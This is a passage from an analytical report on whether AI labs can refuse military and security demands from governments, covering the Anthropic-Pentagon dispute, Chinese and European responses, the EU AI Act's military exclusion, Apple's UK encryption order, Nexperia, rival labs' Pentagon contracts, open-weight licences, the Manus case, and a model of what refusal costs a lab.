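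The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) found a similar view in its survey of Chinese articles. Several commentators argued that a company may choose whether to join a defence programme but can't dictate how the military uses the technology. That is almost exactly the Pentagon's position, and it leaves a company free to stay out, which is more freedom than foreign critics usually think Chinese companies have. But these commentators were writing about America, and the Atlantic Council points out that Beijing benefits from making American AI policy look chaotic. An article claiming the same freedom for Chinese labs would be much better evidence that they have it.

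In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson criticised the US military's "unrestricted application" of AI and warned of a world like that of *The Terminator*, according to AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026). China's own military has asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, McFaul and Bresnick report.

Some Chinese scholars went further and agreed with Anthropic on the substance. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026) reproduces an article from China Daily, a state newspaper, in which Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that today's language models are too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that punishing companies for their safeguards teaches the industry to put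 contracts first. Neither man was quoted on what should happen to a Chinese lab that took the same position, which China Daily was unlikely to ask about.

China's debate about autonomous weapons is more open than its debate about surveillance. In February 2025 the party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, published an article by Zhu Qichao on who is responsible when an AI weapon makes a mistake. Zhu wrote that people are moving from operating these systems to supervising them from outside, and that keeping the weapons within human ethics is one of the field's biggest challenges. ChinaTalk takes the article as a sign that Beijing is still undecided. It calls Zhu a Peking University professor, but Reuters identifies him as a senior colonel who runs a research centre at the military's National University of Defense Technology, which would mean the doubts come from inside the armed forces.

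Other military researchers have practical doubts. Some cited by the Jamestown Foundation found that one version of DeepSeek sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and that tests had used samples too small to trust. The military's newspaper has insisted for years that AI can't replace commanders, though Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this position will last. For now, Chinese officers' distrust of these models is probably a bigger obstacle to autonomous weapons than any objection from the labs.

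## Can a European lab refuse the state?

As of early December 2026, no European AI lab appears to have publicly refused a demand from an army or an intelligence service, partly because Europe has very few labs that could. Mistral is the only one near the frontier. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Germany's Aleph Alpha moved away from building the largest language models in 2024.

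Military buying is also more divided in Europe than in the United States. The EU has no army, and each member state buys for its own forces. A lab that fell out with one defence ministry would lose one mid-sized customer and could still sell to the others, whereas Anthropic fell out with the world's biggest military buyer. European developers have also mostly wanted defence work, so they have had little reason to refuse it.

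### What European developers have agreed to

France's armed forces ministry concluded a three-year framework agreement with Mistral on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making*. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the armed forces and affiliated bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, can use Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't show how much the forces have bought or what they use Mistral's products for.

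Mistral's software will run on French infrastructure. If that means the ministry's own machines, Mistral will have about as much control after delivery as Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which was almost none. Neither side appears to have published any limits on use. Mistral may have negotiated some in private or never asked for any. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that rules on military AI are often unpublished and outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist.

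The company's research for the ministry goes well beyond office software. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists robotics, automation and embedded systems among the subjects. An embedded model runs on the device, so Mistral couldn't offer OpenAI's assurance that its model stays in the cloud. An embedded model could just as well help a drone inspect a ship's hull, so the research doesn't show that Mistral is building an autonomous weapon.

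In February 2025 Mistral also announced a partnership with Helsing, a German military AI company that makes strike drones and software for fighter aircraft. They planned to develop models that combine vision, language and action, so that a military vehicle or aircraft could interpret its surroundings and communicate with its operator. Helsing, which isn't a frontier lab, says it works for democracies and that a human stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions with its HX-2 drone. "On the loop" usually means that a person supervises the weapon and can intervene, a weaker safeguard than requiring a person to approve each attack. Helsing's limit may be fairly close to the one Anthropic wanted, but Helsing already sells weapons and has never had to turn down an army over that limit.

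Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, has come closer to refusing. Its 2024 licence for FLUX.1 dev, a model anyone can download, forbids military and surveillance uses. The company probably gives up very little by this, because armies don't depend on image generators. It would also have trouble enforcing the licence, for the same reason that Unitree couldn't keep its robots out of military exercises.

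When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly got it to promise that the military would not use their technology. In February 2025 Google dropped its own public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, without any European government having to press for it.

### The AI Act leaves armies out

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a public body or a private company. The EU amended Article 2 in 2026, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, published that August, still gives the exclusion as the clearest example of its kind.

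The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, bases the exclusion partly on the treaty rule that leaves national security to the member states. It adds that international law is a more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force.

The Act therefore doesn't forbid the military or an intelligence service from using AI in either of the ways that Anthropic refused. Without breaking the Act, an army could deploy a fully autonomous weapon and an intelligence service could use a model to watch an entire population. Other laws still apply, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law. But a lab that refused this work couldn't tell the ministry that the Act prohibited it, and the Act gives suppliers no right to refuse.

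Most models aren't exclusively military. A lab could sell the same model to a company for writing emails and to a defence ministry for summarising intercepted phone calls.

| What happens | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The lab sells the model to businesses | Yes, with the usual civilian duties |
| The ministry buys the same model and uses it to plan strikes | Not to the ministry's use, even if it modifies the model |
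| The lab builds a separate system only for the ministry | No |
| The ministry passes that system to the police for ordinary investigations | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |
| The lab sells a single system for both purposes from the start | Yes, for the lab, but the ministry can still use it freely for defence |

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) concludes that companies supplying both the civilian and military markets will need at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. That seems too strong, because the recital lets an army use a civilian model that complies. The lab needs a second version only if the army wants something the civilian rules restrict.

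A security agency that also does police work is harder to classify. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a threat to national security must be present or foreseeable, and more serious and specific than the general risk of crime and disorder. As Verfassungsblog notes, nobody can apply that test in advance, when a product goes on the market. A cautious lab could cite this uncertainty as a reason to ask the agency how it intends to use the model. This is limited help, but the Act gives even less to a lab whose only customer is the army.

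### Apple and the British order

The best-documented European case of a technology company resisting a security order comes from Britain, which is outside the EU. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection encrypts iCloud data, including backups, with keys that stay on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the data even with a valid warrant. In early 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice that required it to keep the ability to read its customers' iCloud data, as The Washington Post reported that February. A later court filing indicated that the order covered users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

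Apple responded by withdrawing the feature in Britain. New users could no longer turn it on, and existing users would have to turn it off. Apple said it had never built a backdoor into any of its products and never would. But the British government still got much of what it wanted, because Apple could read the backups of British customers who could no longer use the feature. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have "effectively complied". If the order did apply worldwide, Apple refused the rest of it by leaving the feature on everywhere else.

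Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025 and named the parties and the subject, but gave no details of the order. Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, brought their own claim.

The American government took Apple's side. In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Home Office issued a new order in September, this time aimed at British users. British officials told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing them to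 withdraw the order. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026 (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. The judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers while the Home Office was declining to comment (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The contents of the notice remain secret for now. Almost two years after the first order, no court had decided whether Britain was allowed to make it. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. One of Apple's five arguments is that the law doesn't let the government regulate the security a company offers its customers.

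The government has a serious case. A judge can authorise the police to enter a suspect's home or open a parcel, and officials see no reason why a backup should be different. Police forces say this kind of encryption makes it harder to investigate child sexual abuse, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*. After the November ruling, a government spokesperson said that elected governments and independent judges must decide questions of public safety, not "the boardrooms of technology companies". Pentagon officials made much the same argument about Anthropic but did not mention judges.

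An AI lab could well receive a similar order about its users' private conversations, and it could try to respond as Apple did, by withdrawing the private version of its product. That wouldn't help against a defence ministry that wanted a targeting model. Britain could accept the withdrawal of Apple's feature because the feature was the obstacle, whereas withdrawing a model would deny the ministry what it wanted.

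Apple also had advantages that a European lab would lack. Britain is one of many markets for Apple, and the White House supported the company. The British government allowed it to brief the American vice-president and attorney general, but not Congress. A French lab in a dispute with Paris would have no foreign government supporting it, and accepting foreign help would probably make things worse.

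The public learned about the Apple order through a leak. Other companies may have received orders and complied or argued in private, so the lack of known refusals is weak evidence in Europe too, though not as weak as in China.

### Nexperia and the Dutch minister

The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 against Nexperia. Nobody had used the Act before. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) adds that the minister could block or reverse company decisions.

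The government took no shares in Nexperia, and normal production continued. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government acted because Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving technology, money and other assets to a foreign company. In October a specialised court, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. Members of Nexperia's management had requested these measures, and the government says it was not involved.

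China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia* dates the ban to 4 October, while Taylor Wessing dates it to 14 October. Carmakers, which use large numbers of Nexperia's chips, feared running out. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order after talks with Chinese officials, calling the suspension "a constructive step". Laurens Dassen, an opposition politician, pointed out in the Dutch lower house that less than a week earlier Karremans had told The Guardian he would do it all again.

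The court's measures stayed in place, and a year later the two sides are still fighting over the company. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons to doubt that the previous management had run Nexperia properly, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026). In May Wingtech sued in Dongguan, China, for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control, and the court there froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets. In November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims it had filed in China or risk penalties of up to €300 million, as Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials appointed by the Dutch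 court are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

Nexperia hadn't refused the Dutch state anything, so its case is weak evidence of how a government would treat a lab that refused.

The case is more relevant to a lab that responds to pressure by moving its staff and model weights abroad or finding a foreign buyer. The lab could challenge such an order in court, but Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) notes that a challenge doesn't suspend the order. The minister's main difficulty would be that a lab can copy its weights to another country in hours, while nobody can move a chip factory that fast.

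The order against Nexperia lasted seven weeks. The minister suspended it after another state put pressure on European industry, and Nexperia's legal rights had little to do with the suspension. A lab with a powerful foreign owner might get the same kind of protection. Mistral probably wouldn't, because its largest known outside shareholder is a Dutch company.

### Would European courts protect a lab better?

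Two 2020 judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, give a lab fairly good arguments against a state demand for its users' data. According to Verfassungsblog, data protection law can still cover a military AI system if a private company originally collected the data.

Verfassungsblog also argues that these rulings could override the AI Act's military exclusion, because the exclusion covers private companies as well as governments. This argument is weaker, because the court was interpreting privacy rules that already applied to telecoms companies. It doesn't follow that the EU must regulate military AI when its legislators chose not to. No court has ruled on the point.

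The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that a Russian order requiring Telegram to help decrypt some users' messages was disproportionate, because complying would have meant weakening encryption for everyone. A user brought the case, not Telegram, but the reasoning would help Apple in London and could help an AI lab that received a similar order.

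However, European courts defer to governments on national security, often heavily. The Convention lets states restrict the rights to privacy and free expression for that purpose. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the Strasbourg court accepted in principle that states may intercept communications in bulk and gave them wide discretion over whether to do so, although it found Britain's safeguards inadequate. Regulators defer as well. In February 2026 Britain's information commissioner let the Home Office refuse to say whether it held any information about the Apple notice, even though newspapers had reported the notice a year earlier (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

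European procurement law has a version of the supply-chain risk label. Under a 2009 directive on defence contracts, a ministry can exclude a bidder that it considers not reliable enough to rule out a risk to national security, and it can rely on secret evidence. Such a decision would normally concern a particular contract, and the bidder can ask for a review, so it does much less damage than Pete Hegseth's announcement would have done. But a European ministry that no longer trusted a lab could use the directive to reach much the same result as the D.C. Circuit allowed, with less publicity.

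The American courts were also quicker. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. Apple has waited since early 2025 for a ruling on whether its order was lawful, partly because the British government replaced the first order, which ended the first case. It could do so again. Anthropic's strongest constitutional claim was about free speech, and American law protects corporate speech more strongly than the European Convention does.

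A European lab is probably better protected than an American one if the government wants its users' data. If it refuses a ministry's contract terms and loses the business, European law gives it no clear advantage over an American lab. Nobody has yet tested in a European court whether a government can order a lab to build something for the military.

### What Europeans made of the Anthropic dispute

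European governments have more reason to worry about American labs than about a refusal by Mistral. European companies and ministries depend heavily on American technology, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of Europe's cloud market in 2025. The June 2026 export controls cut European customers off from Fable 5 because of a dispute they had no part in.

Chatham House had warned about something like this in March. It called the treatment of Anthropic a "hammer blow" to trust in American technology, at a time when many countries were already looking for alternatives. Just before the dispute, American officials at the AI summit in Delhi had promoted their country's chips, models and applications as a package and presented the United States as easy to do business with.

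It also concluded that contract negotiators, rather than legislatures or international bodies, were settling whether AI may kill without human oversight or watch whole populations. Binding treaties cover nuclear technology and aviation, but nothing similar exists for AI. The criticism also applies to Europe, because the AI Act leaves military uses to national governments, and the most important European agreement so far, between Mistral and the French ministry, has no published limits.

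*Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026), an opinion piece on the European technology site The Next Web, argued that the dispute was a reason for the EU to keep its AI rules strong. It said that Europe puts its limits in law instead of relying on companies' good intentions, and that Anthropic was trying to write the AI Act's principles into a contract. This describes the civilian rules reasonably well, but the Pentagon dispute was about uses that the Act excludes. A stricter AI Act wouldn't have helped Anthropic unless the member states also gave up the exclusion, and Verfassungsblog shows how hard they have worked to get it. They had already tried to put nearly the same wording into a privacy law in 2021.

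France had chosen Mistral before the Pentagon's ultimatum, partly to keep its defence AI independent of foreign suppliers. If other European ministries do the same, they will avoid both Washington's export controls and American labs' usage policies. They will also depend much more on one French company. That would give Mistral more bargaining power and Paris a stronger reason to use its requisition law if Mistral refused.

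## Can the state get the technology elsewhere, and can the lab leave?

A lab's refusal deprives a government only of what it can't get elsewhere. If a rival will sell a similar model on the government's terms, the refusal disrupts the state's work for a few months and the lab loses a customer. A lab that can't leave the country also remains subject to whatever the state does next, and officials presumably take that into account when they decide how hard to push.

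### How the Pentagon found other suppliers

In mid-February 2026 the Pentagon would have struggled to do without Claude. An official conceded that rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). But the Pentagon was already talking to those rivals, and one source admitted that the dispute with Anthropic was helping to set the tone for the talks (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

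Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed first. Axios reported on 23 February that it had accepted "all lawful use" of its Grok model in classified systems (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). There is no public sign that xAI asked for any limits. OpenAI was "not close" to a deal that day, but it announced one on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman later admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

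OpenAI shared two red lines with Anthropic and added a third, which rules out high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI says that it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and classifiers around the model, and that its security-cleared staff work alongside the government. It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

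The announcement was unpopular. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework the contract, which the two sides hadn't formally signed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new wording bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also rules out deliberate tracking with purchased personal data, the practice Dario Amodei had warned about. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the system without a new agreement.

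Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the government interprets. She also thinks the word "intentionally" could make the ban on surveillance ineffective. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer included detailed profiles of several Americans, the Pentagon could say that it never intended to watch them.

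A former Pentagon official more bluntly called the qualifier a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excludes the NSA at all. Anthropic partly funds the political group Carson co-founded, so he isn't neutral. OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders couldn't check who was right.

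The right to cancel may not protect a lab much either. Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Anthropic also thought it was free to walk away. Tillipman adds that a lab would cancel only after the forbidden use had happened. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration was ready to use "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic withdrew it.

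The safety stack is a better protection, as Tillipman accepts, because it can block a request immediately. Anthropic had no way to see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do. If OpenAI can run its own classifiers on classified requests, it may have stronger enforcement than Anthropic had, even with weaker wording than Anthropic wanted. It's unclear what would happen if the safety stack blocked something lawful. In a January memo on AI, Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models free of policy constraints that might limit lawful military work, and Altman has told staff that they don't get to make operational decisions.

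Google signed in late April, and its terms look weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, the contract has wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

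| Lab | Date of deal | Permitted use | Known limits | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February 2026 | "All lawful use" | None published | Unknown |
| OpenAI | February 2026, amended in March | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional surveillance of Americans; no independent control of weapons where existing rules require a human | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | April 2026 | "Any lawful government purpose" | Surveillance and weapons wording, without a veto | Google must help to adjust them on request |

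Timing may explain the difference. OpenAI negotiated when the Pentagon was in a hurry and had only xAI as a replacement for classified work. Google negotiated two months later, after OpenAI and xAI had signed. But Google may have wanted less, and three deals are too few to tell.

Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, but the company went ahead. In 2018, a similar protest had made Google give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage (Fortune, 2026). This year, Google did leave a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The Pentagon still gave it classified work, so a lab can apparently decline a single project quietly if it cooperates on the rest.

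On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the permitted use only as "lawful operational use". Some of the eight were still finalising details that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

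The list includes fewer potential replacements for Claude than it appears to. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are there largely for their infrastructure. Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up, still hadn't publicly released a model in July, as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. Warren (2026) also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording it had refused Anthropic. Congress had asked for contract details before and hadn't received them.

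Still, the Pentagon got what it needed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading lab changes so often. That seems right. His claim that soldiers prefer ChatGPT to Claude deserves more caution, since he ran the negotiations that failed. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the government's platform, which lacked agents and other connections, rather than the models on it.

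A lab still has some leverage if its model can do something no other model can, which may be why the NSA reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos despite the dispute. But such a lead tends to last only months, and the Pentagon now has other suppliers ready to catch up.

The labs would have more leverage if they refused together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. Labs that objected to surveillance rather than price would have a better defence, but few company lawyers would advise them to sign a pact. xAI had also already agreed to the government's terms.

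### When the weights are public

A military that can download a model's weights doesn't need the supplier's agreement, although using them may breach the licence. DeepSeek first released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that allowed commercial use but forbade military use. Anyone who passed the model on had to include the same restrictions. The next month DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that requires users only to keep the copyright notice and doesn't forbid military use.

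Most of the Chinese military tenders that name DeepSeek came after this change, and contractors who used the newer models probably broke no licence terms. There is no evidence that DeepSeek dropped the ban to please the army. Developers like the MIT licence because they already know what it allows, so a lab could choose it simply to get them to adopt its model.

Meta kept its ban on military, warfare and espionage uses of its Llama models, but the ban didn't work. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it couldn't take the model back, and the public learned of ChatBIT only because the researchers had published a paper. A few days later, Meta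 made an exception to the ban for American national security agencies and their contractors.

To enforce such a licence, a lab first has to discover the breach, which is hard because militaries usually run these models on closed networks. Then it has to win in court. It isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights, since a training process rather than a person produces them. In the United States, if the federal government uses a copyrighted work, the owner can sue for money but can't get an order to stop the use. An American company suing the Chinese army in a Chinese court could expect even less.

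An army that uses an open model still needs someone to buy the chips, install the model on a secure network, connect it to military data and test whether it's reliable enough to use. In China, contractors do much of this work. The developer doesn't owe the army help or repairs, and the MIT licence disclaims all warranties. Michael said in May that the Pentagon was adding suppliers of open models, so it evidently also wants companies to support them.

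The developer can also stop publishing weights. An army can keep using the version it has downloaded, but that version falls further behind newer models, and the strongest models are closed anyway. A lab that publishes a model's weights can therefore no longer refuse the state that model, but it may still be able to refuse the next one. The Pentagon faces a further difficulty because the best open-weights models are Chinese.

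### Leaving China

In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. In January 2026, ByteDance handed majority ownership of the American business to investors led by Oracle. According to Nye and Sun, it structured the deal to keep control of the global platform and the algorithm, which satisfied China's export rules. They conclude that alignment with the state mattered more to ByteDance than profit, but the company had an obvious commercial reason to keep an algorithm it uses everywhere else. Under the export rules, a Chinese lab that is allowed to sell a foreign business may still be barred from selling its core technology.

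Manus, an AI agent company rather than a frontier lab, tried much harder to leave China. It began in Wuhan and Beijing and became famous in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and dismantled its Chinese operations. In December it sold itself to Meta.

China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in March officials called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. Meta said that the deal met all legal requirements. On 27 April, China's main planning agency prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement that didn't name Meta (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

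One lawyer quoted in Yicai Global's *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus* had expected the case to depend on whether Manus's technology was on the export-control list, which China had revised in July 2025. The government used its foreign investment rules instead. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains that the government chose these rules because export and data rules can restrict what a company transfers but can't reverse a change of ownership, and a competition case would have taken longer and required published reasons. The investment rules also let officials call in a deal that nobody had reported to them. Officials had never before used those rules to undo a completed deal.

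The order also referred to the Manus "project" rather than a company. The law firm O'Melveny reads this as a sign that officials disregarded the Singapore headquarters and focused on the Chinese business behind it. By this reasoning, Beijing could still exercise authority over a lab with Chinese founders, technology or research, wherever it registers.

China had no obvious way to enforce such an order in Singapore or California, yet Meta complied. The founders' position in Beijing must have helped China. Meta also had business to protect, since about a tenth of its 2024 revenue came from advertisers based in China.

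Manus has done well since. Its original investors, including Tencent, planned to buy it back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). That would have been a bargain, because by June its annualised revenue had reportedly risen from $100 million to about $500 million. In August it said it would operate independently again, and in October it raised more than $500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. It was also considering a new structure incorporated in China. Beijing brought the company back without destroying it, which is probably a more useful lesson for other founders than a huge fine would have been.

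Other Chinese AI companies are moving their legal base to China. Most of the leading start-ups began with a parent company registered abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, and foreign investors held shares in that parent. A buyer could acquire the parent without directly buying shares in the Chinese business. WireScreen reports that regulators have been pressing companies to give up these structures. StepFun dismantled its structure in April 2026, and Moonshot was reportedly considering doing so before a Hong Kong listing. Zhipu listed as a Chinese company, which left MiniMax as the only start-up with a parent abroad among the five WireScreen studied. Once the parent is Chinese, a foreign buyer has to deal with Chinese regulators from the start.

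The Chinese state has tried to control engineers as well as shares, though engineers are harder to control. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. As far as is known, this was only advice, and much milder than what happened to the founders of Manus. But the Manus case may give researchers reason to wonder whether the advice will become mandatory.

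### Leaving the United States or Europe

An American lab could move its staff and weights abroad quickly, but not its computing power. Anthropic would still be bound by its roughly $900 billion of commitments, since its suppliers would expect payment wherever it had its headquarters. It would also need advanced chips in its new country. American export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington could have a say in whether that country got them.

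Washington could also try to stop a lab from moving its weights abroad by sending an export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. If a lab announced that it was leaving to escape a dispute with the Pentagon, the government could send the letter before the lab moved. The lab could challenge the letter's legal basis, but in the meantime it would have to wait or risk criminal penalties. An order that covered foreign employees, as the June one did, would disrupt the move even inside the lab's American offices.

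The company's owners would face further obstacles. A federal committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, and the president can block them. Under American tax law, a company that moves its parent abroad generally still counts as American if its old shareholders keep at least 80% of the new parent. Investors would also risk losing American government customers, and probably some private ones. Moving abroad might also make it harder for the lab to persuade the Pentagon that it wasn't an adversary.

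Other governments court American labs, usually to get offices, data centres and help with public services. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. OpenAI is also a partner in a huge data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates, which needs American approval for its chips. These arrangements give a lab some presence abroad, but far less than it would need to relocate.

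A lab can more easily threaten to leave a foreign market than its own country. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

Mistral faces fewer legal obstacles to moving than a Chinese lab does, at least within Europe. EU law lets a company move its registered office from one member state to another, and employees who are EU citizens can work in any of them. A sale to an American or Gulf buyer would be harder, because France reviews foreign takeovers of companies that develop sensitive technologies, including AI. But Mistral's business is probably the bigger obstacle, because it sells itself as the European alternative and would have much less to offer customers if it moved to California.

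## What outcome should one expect when a lab refuses?

A dispute between a lab and a government usually goes through four steps:

1. The state makes a demand.
2. The lab accepts, bargains or refuses.
3. If the lab refuses, the state gives way, replaces the lab, punishes it or compels it.
4. If the lab sues, a court may stop the state.

A state can respond to a refusal in more than one way. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic, then replaced and punished it. Both sides also act on what they expect to happen. A lab has little reason to refuse if it expects the state to compel it anyway, and officials who expect to lose in one court may choose a measure that sends the case to another.

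Most disputes should end in bargaining, because an open fight harms both sides. Fights are more likely when one side misjudges the other, or when the lab objects on principle and can't compromise. Anthropic, for example, gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up the last two.

### What a refusal costs

A simple formula gives the expected cost to the lab:

**cost of refusing = value of the lost contract + (chance of punishment) × (chance that no court stops it in time) × (damage)**

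The lost contract is the deal the lab turned down. Punishment is harm beyond the loss of that deal. Damage is what the lab would lose if the punishment took full effect, such as other customers, suppliers or access to a market.

Take a $200 million contract, the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon. The other values are assumptions:

- The chance of punishment is 50%, because the Pentagon punished Anthropic in 2026 but didn't punish Google for a refusal in 2018.
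- The chance that no court stops it in time is 50%, because courts suspended one of Anthropic's two designations and left the other in force.
- The damage is $4 billion, in line with Anthropic's own estimate in court, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports.

The expected cost is then $200 million + 0.5 × 0.5 × $4 billion, or $1.2 billion, of which the contract accounts for only a sixth.

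The damage figure is the hardest to estimate. Four days before Anthropic sued, its chief executive said that the Pentagon's letter left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). Anthropic's executives then told the court that the dispute had disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million, and that one financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract. Both accounts can be true, since a designation can worry customers even if it doesn't legally apply to them. But if only the legal effect mattered and the damage came to $400 million, the expected cost would fall to $300 million.

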